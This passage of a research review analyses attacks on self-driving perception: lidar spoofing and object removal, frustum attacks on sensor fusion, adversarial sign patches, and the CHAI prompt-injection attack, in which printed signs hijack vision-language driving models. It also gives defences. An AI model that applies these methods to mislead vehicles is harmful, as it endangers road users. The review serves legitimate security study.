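Cao and other researchers later tried the reverse, removing real obstacles from the point cloud, in *You Can't See Me* (2022), which they presented at a security conference in 2023. Many lidars keep only the stronger of two reflections that arrive after one pulse, and driving software commonly deletes points that are implausibly close to the sensor. An attacker can therefore use a strong false reflection at very short range to replace the true reflection from a pedestrian. The software then deletes the false one, which leaves a gap in the point cloud where the pedestrian should be.

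This attack is easier in one respect than faking a car, because the injected points need no particular shape. On a VLP-16 lidar, it covered 45 degrees horizontally, or a strip about 8 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. The researchers measured their laser's effect on the sensor and then modelled the effect on perception software. The obstacle detection rates of three camera-lidar fusion models fell by 43% to 76%, even though their cameras still had a clear view.

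Keeping the laser aimed at a moving vehicle while the false reflections stay stable is still difficult, according to researchers quoted in Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*.

Changes in lidar design may matter more. The VLP-16 fires its lasers in a fixed order at fixed intervals, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next. Some newer lidars vary the intervals or give their pulses a signature that the receiver checks. With varied intervals, injected points should scatter over many distances and no longer form the shape of a car. Attacks that remove real objects depend less on timing, because scattered points can still displace the true ones. A signature check should hinder both kinds of attack unless the attacker can copy the signature quickly enough. Success rates measured on a VLP-16 are therefore a poor guide to how a robotaxi with newer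 sensors would perform.

### Whether the sensors protect each other

Designers often argue that a vehicle's other sensors protect it when one is attacked. Cameras, lidar and radar rely on different physics, so a trick that works on one should fail on the rest. If attacks on the camera and the lidar each succeeded half the time, independently, both would succeed at once only a quarter of the time. They would also have to produce the same false object in the same place at the same moment.

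Some experiments suggest that sensor fusion can protect against attacks on a single sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that lidar spoofing that had defeated lidar-only perception could not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. A phantom car in an empty lane has nothing to match it in the camera image. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) examined attacks from inside a car's computers and found that corrupting only the camera data had little effect on safety.

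The second finding arose because the fusion system relied heavily on the lidar's three-dimensional data, so it could tolerate a corrupted camera but was highly vulnerable to a corrupted lidar. The removal attack fits this pattern. If a fusion model needs lidar points before it accepts an obstacle, it may miss a pedestrian in clear view of the camera.

Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that fusion does not catch. A camera estimates an object's direction well but its distance poorly. Everything that could appear inside a given box in the image lies within a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off that widens away from the lens. False lidar points inside a real car's frustum agree with the camera image even at the wrong distance. Duke University's *WARNING* explains that a few such points in front of or behind a car can shift its apparent position by several metres.

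Simple geometry gives a rough limit on how far the lidar's distance estimate can shift. Suppose a car is 20 metres ahead and the software accepts a match when the lidar's projected box and the camera's box have an intersection over union of at least one half. If false points increase the lidar's estimate to a distance z, the projected box shrinks by a factor of 20/z in both width and height, and the intersection over union is (20/z)². It stays above one half until z reaches about 28 metres. Similarly, the estimate could fall to about 14 metres. A following car could therefore brake too late or unnecessarily even though the software accepts the match.

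Hallyburton and colleagues tested an attack on eight perception algorithms, including some that combine camera and lidar data. All eight were significantly vulnerable, and the attacker needed no knowledge of their internals. The researchers could also sustain the attack over time, which misled the car's tracking and control. The attack's main limitation is that it needs a real object to work with, so it cannot make a fake car appear on an empty road.

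A single physical object can deceive both a camera and a lidar without synchronised signals. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at once. They optimised the shape of a three-dimensional object so that both camera and lidar detectors would miss it. The shape affects both the shading in the image and the positions of the lidar points, so one design can target both sensors. *Malicious attacks against multi-sensor fusion in autonomous driving* (2024) added radar. On a real-world testbed, two small adversarial objects continuously hid a vehicle from a system that combined all three sensors. This is the most direct evidence that adding a third sensor does not solve the problem.

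Two other recent results are weaker than they sound because neither tested a physical attack. In their April 2026 review, Khan and colleagues proposed, but did not build, an attack that would project an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting matching points into the lidar. They instead pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, and the model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026), by two of the review's authors, extended the test to 400 recorded street scenes. The model detected the false object in 342 of them (85.5%), slightly more often for cars (88%) than for pedestrians (83%).

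Both tests assume that the attacker has already produced perfect false data, but the review lists the obstacles to this: car cameras have infrared filters, a projected pattern blurs with distance, and the two false signals must coincide within tens of milliseconds. The choice of model is also a problem, because both tests used PointPillars, which the review describes in one place as lidar-only and in another as a fusion model. Khan and Hasan took their false objects from real cars and pedestrians in other scenes, and a good lidar detector should find those whatever the camera image contains. The 85.5% is therefore weak evidence about whether the false camera image made any difference.

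The wider literature has similar gaps. Khan and colleagues sorted 48 studies into 20 attack methods and found that only seven studies attacked fusion, three of them by manipulating a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included any real-world testing, and fewer still covered a range of weather and light. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the cost of closed tracks and instrumented cars, and to the difficulty of synchronising attacks on several sensors.

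In August 2026, Calipari and colleagues, a group from Munich, presented a "perspective-shift" attack on both lidar and cameras. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports that the attacker puts a specific tape over the sensor, but gives no success rate. The attacker must touch the car, so the attack cannot target passing traffic, but robotaxis park and wait in public places with their sensors within reach. An inspection before each trip would probably find the tape, unless someone applied it after the inspection.

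### Checks against physics and between sensors

Some defences work inside the lidar. Cao and colleagues suggested narrowing the angle from which the receiver accepts light, or filtering out unwanted wavelengths, with some loss of range and sensitivity. They also suggested firing pulses in an unpredictable pattern, and occasionally switching the transmitter off to check for reflections that should not exist. Those two measures depend on the attacker having to predict the pulses. They cannot expose a mirror or a specially shaped object, because the lidar's own pulses produce the misleading data.

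Other checks look for detected objects that are physically implausible. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so if the lidar still receives reflections from the road directly behind a detected car, the car is probably not there. A nearby car should also return more than 60 points unless something hides part of it, and software can check whether anything stands in front. These checks assume that the attacker can inject only a few points and has to place them in the open. The limit on points may not last, since Cao and colleagues raised the number from 10 to about 100 with improved equipment. The frustum attack avoids having to place points in the open by putting them near a real car. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the frustum attack evaded three defences against lidar spoofing: CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher.

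The most commonly proposed defence is to compare the sensors' data. *What Would Trojans Do?* added a monitor that estimates when the data disagree, and tracked objects separately in the lidar and camera data before merging the tracks. Together, these measures significantly reduced the attacks' success. Cao and colleagues note that such a defence needs most of the sensors to be working correctly. With one camera and one lidar there is no majority, so a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Radar could help settle it if the object appears in the radar's coarse data. Comparing sensors would not detect an object designed to mislead all of them, because their data would not disagree.

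Sensors also disagree when they are not under attack. The lidar that made the recordings Khan and Hasan used takes about 100 milliseconds per rotation, during which a car crossing at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres. Unless the software corrects for this motion, the check for disagreement has to tolerate errors of that size, and an attacker can hide a small shift within the tolerance. Khan and colleagues found that researchers often recommend fusion to counter an attack on one sensor without testing whether it would stop that attack.

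A car can also wait to see whether an object persists before braking. This assumes that the attacker cannot keep the deception going, but when Cao and colleagues reused successful 60-point patterns on the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving, the patterns still worked more than 75% of the time on average. Waiting also delays the response to real hazards. At ten lidar frames a second, requiring ten consecutive detections would delay braking by about a second.

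## Tests of attacks on whole vehicles

Most of the laboratory studies measured component-level success, image by image. Researchers measure system-level success by counting the drives in which a car runs a stop sign, hits a pedestrian or brakes for no reason. An attack can do well on the first measure and fail completely on the second, because a car approaching a sign records dozens of images and may need to detect the sign in only a few of them.

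### Stop signs in a simulated car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured this gap for stop signs. They took three published hiding attacks, two of them from Eykholt's and Jia's teams, and printed the patterns on full-size signs. They put the signs at the roadside, where a car would pass them, and filmed from 45 metres away down to 4 metres. Earlier researchers had often filmed while moving straight towards the sign. Wang and colleagues then ran four object detectors on the video to measure how often each missed the sign at each distance.

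The driving was simulated. The software deleted stop-sign detections at random, at the rates measured outdoors, and passed the rest to a tracker, a path planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the car's braking changed what it sensed next. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

Across the five pairings of attack and detector, the attacks' component-level success rate ranged from 5.2% to 71.2% and averaged about 45%, but the car never ran a stop sign.

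The 71.2% is less impressive when compared with the miss rate for an unaltered sign, and an attack's average miss rate means little without that comparison. The figure is an average over nine distance bands for an old detector, YOLO v2, which also missed the unaltered sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the stickers added only about five percentage points.

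### Why the car still stopped

The tracker explains much of the result. With Apollo's settings, it adds an object to the car's list after four consecutive detections and removes it after six consecutive misses. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. From 15 to 20 metres away, YOLO v3 detected one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames. If frames are independent, YOLO v3 would detect the sign in any four consecutive frames about two-thirds of the time, and would miss it in six consecutive frames less than once in a million. The car therefore had the sign on its list before it had to brake.

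Distance was also a problem for the attacks, which worked best far away, where the sign occupies few pixels, and worst close up. To make the car run the sign, an attacker needs the detector to keep missing it until the car can no longer stop in time. Misses after that point don't help the attacker, nor do misses from so far away that the detector couldn't have found any sign.

The attacks' designers had not taken the car's motion into account. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose a car starts at distance D₀ and drives at a constant speed v, while its camera takes η frames a second. By the time the sign has grown to s pixels, the camera has taken

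F = (η/v)(D₀ − fL/s)

frames. Differentiating gives dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²), so the number of frames at each size falls with the square of the size. A sign appears 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 60 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if every size were equally common.

Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the correct mix of sizes and restricted them to the distances that affect braking. They tested six combinations of attack and speed in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. The original patterns had caused no violations in these combinations. The redesigned ones caused violations in 10% to 100% of runs, about 70% on average. The violation rate was 20% when only the sizes were corrected and 28% when only the distances were restricted.

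The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 worked far more often at higher speeds, making the car run the sign in 10% of trials at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking further away, where the attack is stronger, and so does a car that brakes gently. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, the original YOLO v5 pattern never caused a violation at 35 mph. When the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, which lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, the same pattern succeeded in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. The finding that old attacks do nothing therefore depends partly on the car braking late and hard.

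Wang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that hides the pedestrian wearing it from a detector. The existing design led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and their redesign raised this to 82%. Those runs used only camera detections, and the researchers suggest that checking these against lidar would make such attacks harder.

The simulation probably also makes the car look safer than it is, because it deleted detections independently. Consecutive frames from a real camera are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next. Six misses in a row are therefore much more likely than the calculation above implies. The attackers also had full access to the detector, and nobody has repeated the test with a complete driving system on a road.

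### Sign recognition in four production cars

Much of the same team then tested commercially available cars. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent models with camera-based sign recognition, a driver-assistance function that displays signs on the dashboard. To protect the manufacturers, they said only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

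One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers used three hiding attacks and designed each on two detectors of their own, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. That made six patterns for each function and 30 combinations, all of which were transfer attacks.

The team ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A person started each car about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise it, and drove past at 5 mph, the building's speed limit. The team made three passes for each combination. An attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every pass.

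The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it succeeded on all three passes, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%. These rates are not fully comparable with the test's result, because those papers mostly counted frames on research models and this test counted whole passes.

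Two of the six patterns hid the stop sign every time from the car that recognised both kinds of sign, but none hid a speed limit from it. These were the only two successes, and both patterns came from the attacks with the lower published transfer rates. Jia and colleagues' attack, which had the highest rate and had already fooled a production car when its inventors tested it, failed against all four. Published transfer rates were thus a poor guide to which cars were vulnerable.

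With only three passes per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every pass in one test out of eight, so a single combination with no successes proves little. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much stronger evidence that these attacks seldom transfer. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every vehicle sold by the five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

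Results read from a dashboard display are also weak evidence of how a robotaxi would behave. A person was driving, and no car had to stop for a sign. The cars apparently relied on the camera alone, and no map could have contained signs that the researchers had just put up on a roof. A robotaxi might use a stored map of its area to identify a stop sign that its camera missed or to reject a new sign that isn't on the map, but it has no driver to notice a mistake.

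### A memory for signs

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remember signs. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds, then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had gone by.

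Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for at most three seconds, but these cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they pass that position. The researchers call this spatial memorization. The design is sensible because a driver needs to know the speed limit even if a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view.

A car with a memory has many chances to defeat a hiding attack, because one successful detection is enough. But memory cannot fully explain the results on the roof, because the car without a memory resisted all six patterns aimed at it, and the only car the attacks fooled had one.

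### All moments or any moment

The effect of memory is easy to calculate. Divide the approach to a sign into m moments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it, and let pᵢ be the probability that an attack succeeds at moment i. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, while an appearing attack needs only one. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are

P(hide) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ = ∏pᵢ

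P(appear) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Over 20 independent moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign for the whole approach with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment puts a false sign on the display at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The hiding attack is nine times as successful by the usual component-level measure, but about one-seventh as likely to succeed over the whole approach, which is what matters to the driver.

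In a real approach, the moments are correlated because the print, the sunlight and the detector stay the same, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next. In the extreme case, all 20 moments succeed or fail together, and the probabilities return to 90% for hiding and 10% for appearing. In an intermediate case, where the moments form four independent blocks of five and each block succeeds or fails as a unit, hiding succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, about 66%, and appearing with probability about 34%. Correlation makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely, and in this last example it reverses which of the two is more likely to succeed.

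The tests on the roof suggest that an attack's success at one moment is strongly correlated with its success at others. In every combination tested, the attack succeeded on all three passes or failed on all three. If each pass had 20 independent moments, an attack would need a success rate of nearly 99% at each moment to have a 50% chance of hiding a sign on three passes in a row. A simpler explanation is that a given pattern consistently works or consistently fails on a given car in given light, but three passes on one afternoon are not enough to confirm this.

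The number of moments also depends on speed. If the car covers a distance d at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, then m = d/(vt). At 5 mph, 50 metres takes about 22 seconds, so if t is one second, the car gets about 22 moments. At 30 mph it gets about four. The slow driving on the roof therefore made hiding harder than it would be on a street, at least if the moments are fairly independent. However, t is uncertain because one second was the shortest display the researchers tried. A car that can store a sign from a single frame would have dozens of moments even at 30 mph.

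Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to attack success rates they had measured outdoors on research detectors, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the three hiding attacks succeeded in 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% of frames. With memory, their estimated success rates fell to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. For transfer attacks, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The attack that succeeded in 87.1% of frames also has an appearing version, which succeeded in only about a third as many frames. With memory, however, the appearing version's estimated success rate was 87.6%, almost twice that of the hiding version.

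These estimates count the hiding attack as a failure if the car detects the sign at any point before reaching it. That suits a test of what the car displays, but a car at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so a detection at 6 metres comes too late. The 87.1% attack was weakest between 5 and 10 metres, where it worked in 56.6% of frames. If each five-metre band out to 30 metres counts as one chance to detect the sign, multiplying the attack's success rates gives a 39% chance that it hides the sign across all six bands, but an 81% chance that it hides the sign until the car is too close to stop.

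The figures also cast doubt on part of the earlier simulation. It used sign images from this attack's inventors, which YOLO v3 missed in only 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The version that Wang and colleagues later made succeeded in 99.2% of frames at the same distance. With that version, the simulated car might well have run the sign.

Because the car remembers signs it has detected, a defence against a hiding attack only has to let the car detect the sign once, early enough to respond, while a defence against an appearing attack has to reject the false sign at every moment. The car could require more evidence before it stores a sign, but it would then sometimes miss real signs that are visible only briefly.

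### A newer attack that makes signs appear

A car that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that detectors recognise as traffic signs. They tested two production cars from leading brands, with ten passes for each arrangement, and the cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of passes. After each pass, the researchers moved the car away and made sure that its memory was clear. They had no access to the cars' software. When they showed stop-sign versions to 121 people, only 21% thought the picture contained a real stop sign.

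The result fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier, but it does not prove that memory is the reason, because the new pattern also works on more detectors. In a digital comparison, an older appearing pattern fooled the detector it was designed on in 98.6% of images, but seven others in only 0.5% to 20.4%. The new pattern fooled all eight in an average of 82.7% of images. Poor transfer between detectors, rather than memory, could also explain many of the failures on the roof.

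Ma and colleagues then tested whether a false stop sign would stop a simulated self-driving car. Their pattern caused a needless stop in all ten runs, and the older patterns caused none. The older patterns were detected only at short range, about 15 metres in an outdoor check of one of them, which left the driving software too little time to respond. The new pattern worked from about 30 metres and stayed effective over many more frames. A car has to detect the false sign early and for longer to plan a stop, whereas a single detection may be enough to fool a display with a memory.

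### Hardware tests on small vehicles

Few researchers can let an attack steer a full-size car, so some use small robots. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, worked with two inexpensive research vehicles, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, and took their measurements on the X3. The X3 follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network takes the lower half of each camera image as input and outputs a point to aim for, which a simple controller converts into a steering command.

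The researchers made ten runs for each attack. Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. In the one physical attack, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The average steering deviation was 0.274, in the units of the vehicle's steering command, compared with 0.018 in runs with no attack. The vehicle's processing speed barely changed, so a monitor that checks only for an overloaded computer would not detect the attack.

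The remaining attacks assumed that the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software. The strongest attack on the camera images produced a deviation of 0.419, but the attack program ran on the vehicle's own processor and made each frame take about 35 times as long to process, so the delay may have caused some of the deviation. Overwriting the steering command produced an average deviation of 0.723, but the results varied so much that the difference from normal driving was not statistically significant.

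The projector result shows a perception error changing the steering of a physical vehicle, which the sign tests did not show. It also suggests why steering may be easier to disturb than stopping at a sign. This network converts each image directly into a steering target, without tracked objects or a memory of earlier frames to offset a bad one. In simulation, *AD²* (2026) likewise found that disturbing only some frames significantly degraded learned agents' driving.

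It is uncertain how far the robots' behaviour carries over to cars, because the robots have one camera, no lidar or radar, no map and no defences, and they move at walking pace. Nguyen and colleagues recorded steering commands but did not measure whether the vehicle left its lane or hit anything. A small steering deviation can take a car off the road if it persists, even though a large one may do no harm if it lasts only a tenth of a second.

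## Attacks on driving models that learn end to end or read text

The small robot that followed projected lane lines steered directly from its camera images. Researchers have built much larger driving systems on the same principle, and some include models that can read signs and answer questions about a scene.

### One learned model in place of several parts

An end-to-end model replaces the usual pipeline of detector, tracker and planner with a single neural network that converts sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. The network is often trained to reproduce the paths that expert drivers took.

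Training all the stages together lets the network use details that an object list would leave out. But its internal stages exchange numbers with no assigned meaning, which makes errors hard to catch. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that many attack detectors check an object detector's boxes and scores, which an end-to-end model may not produce.

Most such systems still have some conventional parts. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine complete, open-source driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a research competition held in a simulator. In six of them, the network predicts waypoints, the positions the car should pass through, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and throttle commands.

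Some developers add a vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text, to handle edge cases. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHAI* that a model with broad general knowledge may cope with an unfamiliar scene. In DriveLM, a research system, such a model answers a series of questions, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, before being asked what the car should do.

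### Patches that stopped cars but could not steer them

Wong and colleagues attacked three of the Leaderboard agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, which use cameras but no lidar. They had a copy of each agent's network and optimised a patch against it. They then placed the patch in a simulated town and let the complete, unmodified agent drive past it.

A patch on a straight road stopped all three agents before they completed the route. The attack on TCP worked in all three trials. A patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did one optimised without allowing for the simulator's colours and lighting. The researchers had switched off lighting effects on the patch itself, so a printed patch in changing daylight would probably be less reliable.

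Steering was much harder to disturb. Some patches were meant to pull the car into the oncoming lane, and others to make it miss a right turn. They changed the direction that the networks in TCP and NEAT predicted, but the cars stayed on course. Both agents compare the predicted path with the next GPS point on the route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. With this rule switched off, the patch made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still made the turn, probably because its controller sets the steering from the current error in direction, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. NEAT did leave its lane when the researchers, with the rule still off, replaced the network's output with a constant false direction, so the patch's effect was apparently too small or too brief to do the same.

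The GPS route gave the agents a second source of information about direction, but these camera-only agents had no second source to confirm that the road ahead was clear, which may be why they did not correct the false stops. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town, but whether it does so in the rest is uncertain. They also cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving.

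*Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against newer end-to-end planners on recorded drives. For one planner, DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that left unsafely little time before a possible collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. The test was not closed-loop because the drives were recorded.

### Disturbed cameras and an undisturbed lidar

Sahu and colleagues tested two agents that combine cameras with lidar, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic. They disturbed only the camera images, in three ways. The first imitated the blur that sound waves can cause by shaking a camera's stabiliser, and the second imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can produce. The third added false objects to the image data, which is a digital attack, not a physical one.

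The Leaderboard's driving score is

DS = R × ∏pⱼ

where R is the percentage of the route completed and each infraction j multiplies the score by a penalty pⱼ. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, so blurring every 11th frame means about two blurred frames a second.

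| Agent | Frames blurred | Driving score | Collisions | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser | Every 11th | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Transfuser | All | 0.13 | 11 | 3 |
| Interfuser | None | 74.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 26.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interfuser | All | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

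Transfuser had three collisions even though its lidar was working. Its score of 18 is 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, and the factor of 0.5 means that one of the collisions was with a pedestrian.

Interfuser generally lost less of its score, which Sahu and colleagues credit to a safety controller that limits the car's actions. The controller also made the car so cautious that, even without an attack, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The controller relies on a map of nearby objects produced by the same network that plans the path, so bad camera images can corrupt both. With every frame blurred, Interfuser collided once every 52 metres and Transfuser once every 67 metres. Interfuser had two collisions in total, compared with Transfuser's eleven, but it covered only 9% of the route.

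The other two disturbances gave erratic results. Strong interference stopped Transfuser almost at once when applied to every frame, left its score at 100 when applied to every fourth frame, and cut the score to 21.6 when applied to every 11th. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one. The scores appear to come from single runs, in which a small change in timing can alter the surrounding traffic. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences between settings mean little.

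### Signs that a model treats as instructions

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") depends on the model reading a sign correctly, whereas blur and patches corrupt what a model perceives. Burbano and colleagues put ordinary words on a sign, and the model treated them as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals, but must know the questions the car sends to the model and be able to test signs on a copy of it.

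A sign's colours mattered as well as its words. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, DriveLM's questions led GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to answer correctly that the car should stop, despite a sign reading "Proceed". The answer changed when the same word appeared in different colours.

The researchers therefore searched over both wording and appearance. First, a language model proposed short commands, received the results of each trial and proposed more, until it had built a list of promising phrases. A second program then tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour. It kept the most successful designs, made similar ones more likely in the next round and repeated the process. The goal was to solve

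max over π of Σᵢ 1[f(q, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ]

where π is the design of the sign, g(Iᵢ, π) is photograph i with the sign added, q is the set of questions, f is the model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of photographs on which the sign works. Using many photographs favours a sign that also works in scenes the attacker has not seen.

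When GPT-4o answered DriveLM's questions, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of the images used in the search and 81.9% of new ones. A separate comparison tested only commands to proceed. Phrases from the search worked 66% of the time in plain colours, and a randomly chosen phrase with optimised colours worked 58% of the time. Optimising both the phrase and the colours raised the rate to 84%.

InternVL, a smaller model with openly available weights, was less affected. The researchers also tested both models on a small robotic car in a corridor. Another robot blocked the car's path and had a printed sign either on it or beside it. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model chose the attacker's action.

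| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM's questions, new images | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robotic car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL often chose the dangerous action even when no sign was present, so on DriveLM's questions the attack raised the rate of that choice by only 18 percentage points, compared with 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition. If they are right, a model that reads real signs better may also be easier to hijack. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, though the researchers give only one driving example for each.

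The DriveLM test used still photographs of streets, and the researchers scored the robotic car photo by photo, so none of these driving results is a crash rate. In their only closed-loop test, a sign diverted a simulated drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of flights.

A pattern without words may work too. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards and tested three vision-language models built for driving. The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The study did not measure collisions. When Burbano and colleagues tried a wordless patch on a drone's landing model, it succeeded only 10% of the time. The models, tasks and methods differed, so comparing the two studies does not show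 whether words are more effective than patterns.

### Why a model can mention pedestrians and still turn

In one CHAI example, the model identified the pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic signals, yet answered "Turn left", which would take the car across the crossing. On the robotic car, the model's output mentioned a possible collision and then cited a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving forward was safe.

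In a pipeline, the planner can treat a listed pedestrian as a hard constraint and reject any path that passes too close to her. A vision-language model generates its answer one word at a time from all its input, including the image, the questions and its own earlier answers. The word "pedestrians" makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but rules none out. A sign can outweigh it, particularly if the model interprets the sign as a traffic signal. The model's stated reasons are also generated text and may not accurately describe how it chose the action.

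The model also has no reliable way to tell who put up a sign, because every sign reaches it as pixels, with nothing to mark it as official. A "TURN RIGHT" sign, for example, might guide a car around a roadblock or over a cliff (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026, *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*).

Chang and colleagues also criticise the CHAI test for asking the model what the vehicle should do without giving it an instruction that conflicts with the sign. The test may therefore mainly measure whether the model can read, rather than whether it would abandon its task. In their own tests of seven models, agents often made little use of text in the scene, even when they could read it well. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that a driving model that reasons in words often ignored clearly written malicious instructions. Those instructions were in the model's text input, not on a sign,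 so the result is only indirect evidence against CHAI.

### Whether production cars are exposed

The main objection to CHAI is that nobody has shown it working on a production car. GPT-4o and InternVL are general-purpose models, and the driving tests had no separate collision check to stop the vehicle. Wong and colleagues' results partly support this objection, since a simple GPS rule was enough to override a misled network.

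Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, said in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) that the attack would matter only if a car relied on a single vision-language-action model for all its sensing and control. It said it combines several AI models with safety limits it calls mathematically provable. A source at an unnamed self-driving firm told Ismail that some companies claim to use AI end to end, but that no production car is yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

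These statements do not specify which cars use a vision-language model in a lesser role, or how much influence it has there. They are also companies' descriptions of their own products, not test results. A collision check would help against a sign that directs a car into pedestrians, but it might not react to one that sends the car the wrong way down an empty street. Mobileye's system can address such cases by giving less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have not followed, but the first few cars to reach a genuine detour sign would have the same reason to discount it.

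### Defences against text and disturbed images

Making the model ignore all text would defeat CHAI, but the car would then miss real instructions, such as a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues note that checking who wrote a sign is feasible only where the trusted people are known in advance, which is not the case on a public street.

Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences made agents ignore too many useful signs. Their alternative separates perception from decision-making and assesses whether each visual instruction is reliable. They report that it preserved more than 95% of helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Their main tests covered image editing and household tasks, so those figures may not apply to driving.

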